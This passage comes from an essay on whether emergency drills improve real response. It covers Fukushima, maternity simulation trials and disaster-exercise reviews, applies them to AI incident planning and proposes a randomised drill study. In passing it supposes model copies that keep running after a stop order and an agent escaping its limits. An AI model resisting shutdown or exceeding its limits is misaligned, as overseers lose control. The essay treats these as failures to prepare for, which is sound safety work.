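Three reactor cores melted at the plant after an earthquake cut it off from the electricity grid on 11 March 2011 and the tsunami that followed flooded its emergency generators and electrical panels. In the control room shared by reactors 1 and 2, the battery supply also failed, so operators lost the lights and most of their instruments. Staff took batteries from cars to read the water levels. An emergency cooling system at reactor 1 had largely stopped, but managers at the plant's emergency centre believed for hours that it was working.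 The operators had no practical experience of running it.

More realistic drills might have helped the operators notice sooner that reactor 1 had lost its cooling, but they could not have replaced the flooded equipment. An exercise would probably have made the most difference years earlier, if planners had asked what staff would do without any power for two days and the company had bought equipment in response.

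Some preparation meant for other purposes did help. After an earthquake damaged another of its plants in 2007, the company built an earthquake-resistant emergency centre and stationed fire engines at Fukushima Daiichi. In March 2011 the staff directed the response from that centre and used fire engines to pump water into the reactors, a step the plant's accident procedures did not include. A secure place to work and a mobile pump are useful in many accidents, including ones that planners have wrongly ruled out.

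### Studies that counted patients

Some medical emergencies, especially in maternity wards, are common enough for researchers to measure what happens to patients. In 2000, Southmead Hospital in Bristol began yearly training for all its maternity staff that included simulated emergencies. A 2006 study of 19,460 births before and after the change found that the number of babies in poor condition five minutes after birth fell from 86.6 to 44.6 per 10,000, and the number with brain injury from lack of oxygen fell from 27.3 to 13.6. The study had no comparison hospital, so other changes in care during those years might explain part of the improvement.

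A randomised trial in Scotland, published in 2020, then tested a training package that had grown out of the Bristol work, with 12 maternity units starting at randomly assigned times. Among 87,204 births, the share of babies in poor condition rose from 1.32% before the training to 1.59% after it. After adjusting for a general upward trend, the researchers found that the odds of poor condition were 21% lower with training, though the result was also compatible with no effect. When they used the units' actual start dates, the benefit disappeared. Two units never began the training, and its content varied widely among the others.

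A Dutch trial published in 2017 had a similar result. It randomly assigned 24 maternity units to a one-day team course in a simulation centre or to no course, and followed 28,657 women. Overall, complications were equally common in both groups, but injuries to babies whose shoulders had become stuck during birth were about half as common after the course. A later analysis suggested that this benefit faded after about three months.

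A 2008 study of real cardiac arrests at a Chicago teaching hospital found that doctors trained on a simulator followed the guidelines in 68% of their actions, against 44% for doctors with traditional training. The simulator-trained doctors' patients were not significantly more likely to survive, but the study was small and could easily have missed a modest effect. It also compared existing groups of doctors, who may have differed in other ways.

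In these studies, training often improved what staff did but improved patients' outcomes much less reliably. The encouraging Bristol result came from a hospital that designed its own training and kept repeating it, whereas the Scottish trial tested a package that many hospitals adopted from somebody else. An AI company that buys a ready-made tabletop exercise is more like the Scottish hospitals and has less reason to expect a benefit. Maternity staff also practise for emergencies that specialists understand, with treatments known to work, so the benefit for failures of unknown cause could well be smaller.

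### What the reviews of the evidence conclude

In *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues (2023) selected 29 studies from more than 16,000 search results. They write that exercises are without doubt "an excellent tool" for improving disaster planning and response, but report no evidence of a long-term positive effect on preparedness for public health emergencies, which makes it difficult to show that exercises work for whole institutions. They also found no evidence that current methods of assessing exercises are effective.

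Their enthusiasm therefore goes beyond their data. In one of the few randomised trials they include, 60 nurses in India were taught disaster response, and those who discussed cases did better on multiple-choice questions than those who took part in simulations. That kind of test may favour discussion, and a nurse who knows the right answer on paper might still not be able to carry it out on a crowded ward.

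Chambers and colleagues are more cautious in their 2025 review of 15 studies. They call the effect of exercises on performance in real emergencies "an underdeveloped area of research", with a few supporting studies in health care and among first responders. Their review cannot settle whether exercises improve real response, because they were looking for ways to improve exercise design and excluded studies that reported only what an exercise had achieved.

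Neither review shows that exercises fail. The lack of evidence also matters less when a drill is used to find faults. If a drill reveals that two copies of a model kept running after the order to stop, the company has learned something useful even if no trial has shown that drills save lives. The claim that taking part makes people respond better months later needs better evidence, because organisations use it to justify their largest and most expensive exercises.

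### When exercises seem to help, and what carries over to AI

Exercises probably help most when they are recent. The Manchester responders said repeatedly that their roles were fresh in their minds, and one doubted that their own work would have gone as smoothly six months after the exercise. The Dutch trial also suggests that recent practice helps. This should apply to AI failures whatever their cause, so a company could add a drill just before risky work, such as a new round of hacking tests or a restart after an incident.

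AI planners can't expect an exercise to resemble the real event as closely as Socrates did. It simulated a suicide bombing with 187 casualties, and two months later the same hospitals received the victims of a real one. But the hospitals' main task was to match patients to beds, surgeons and blood, which would have been much the same after a train crash. This supports building AI exercises around actions that would be needed for many different causes, although such practice may not be enough against an unfamiliar failure. In the aviation experiments, varied practice gave pilots no clear advantage against a fault unlike any they had practised.

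Exercises should use the same plan that staff will use in a real emergency. The health services trusted their draft on the night because they had seen it work, while the police had three versions of theirs. This lesson applies well to AI failures and is easy to follow. Organizers can ask players to open the plan from wherever they would look for it at three in the morning, and evaluators can check whether they all open the same version. But rehearsal can also make staff confident in a plan that rests on a false assumption, as Fukushima's did about electricity.

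Repairing faults before an emergency carries over best to real response, since nobody has to predict the cause. An overloaded duty manager will slow the response to a theft, a software fault or an agent that has escaped its limits. Organisations can easily avoid the repair by blaming the artificial conditions of the exercise, as happened with Winchester Accord, or by recording vague lessons, as the British government did after Exercise Cygnus. To help with the first problem, the team should repeat the relevant part without the artificial condition before anyone dismisses a fault as a product of the exercise. If Greater Manchester Police had put the duty officer back in the control room and run the first hour again, it would probably have seen the same overload. One of the studies that Chambers and colleagues reviewed, based on more than 30 exercises, recommends building the next exercise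 around problems that earlier ones revealed, and choosing the scenario afterwards.

### A study that AI companies could run

AI companies could produce better evidence than most of these fields have, because on-call teams are numerous and a test can take an hour. The most useful experiment would compare varied scenarios with fixed ones:

1. Several companies enrol their on-call teams, and the researchers randomly assign the teams within each company to two groups.
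2. Every team does a one-hour drill each month for six months. One group gets the same kind of failure each time, with the same signs. The other gets different causes, misleading signs and some false alarms.
3. Three months after the last drill, each team receives an alert it has not been told to expect, during an ordinary shift. It concerns a failure that neither group has practised, which a harmless program acts out on an isolated copy of the company's systems.
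4. On another day, each team receives a false alarm.
5. Evaluators who do not know which group a team belonged to record the emergency class it chose, the time it took and when the last copy stopped.

A third group that kept to its normal routine would show whether either kind of drill was better than none. The three-month gap matters because a test held the next day would mostly measure short-term memory.

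The number of teams depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. Let *d* be the difference between the groups' average times, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much times vary from team to team. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

*n* = 16 / *d*²

Suppose the time to stop the last copy has a standard deviation of 20 minutes. If varied practice saves 20 minutes, *d* is 1 and the study needs 16 teams in each group. If it saves only 10 minutes, *d* is 0.5 and the study needs 64 in each group. Two groups of 16 teams, with four people in each team, would spend 768 working hours on the drills, which several large companies could easily supply between them. Finding 128 comparable teams for the larger study would be much harder, and the researchers would probably have to include cloud providers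 and other firms that run AI agents.

Engineers move between teams and talk to each other, so the fixed group may hear about the varied scenarios, which would shrink the difference between the groups. Managers may start the drills late or shorten them, as happened in Scotland, so the researchers should record what each team actually did. Companies might withhold an embarrassing result unless they have agreed beforehand to publish it. Staff should consent in general terms to tests without notice, and managers should not use the results in appraisals.

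An unannounced test is still a simulation. Researchers could get closer to real conditions by following the same teams for another year and measuring how they handle genuine alerts. Serious AI emergencies are rare, but companies that run many agents receive real alerts all the time, and their systems already record when each alert arrived and when somebody acted on it. If teams with varied practice escalated ambiguous alerts sooner, without stopping more work needlessly, that would be evidence about real response that the Manchester survey could not provide.
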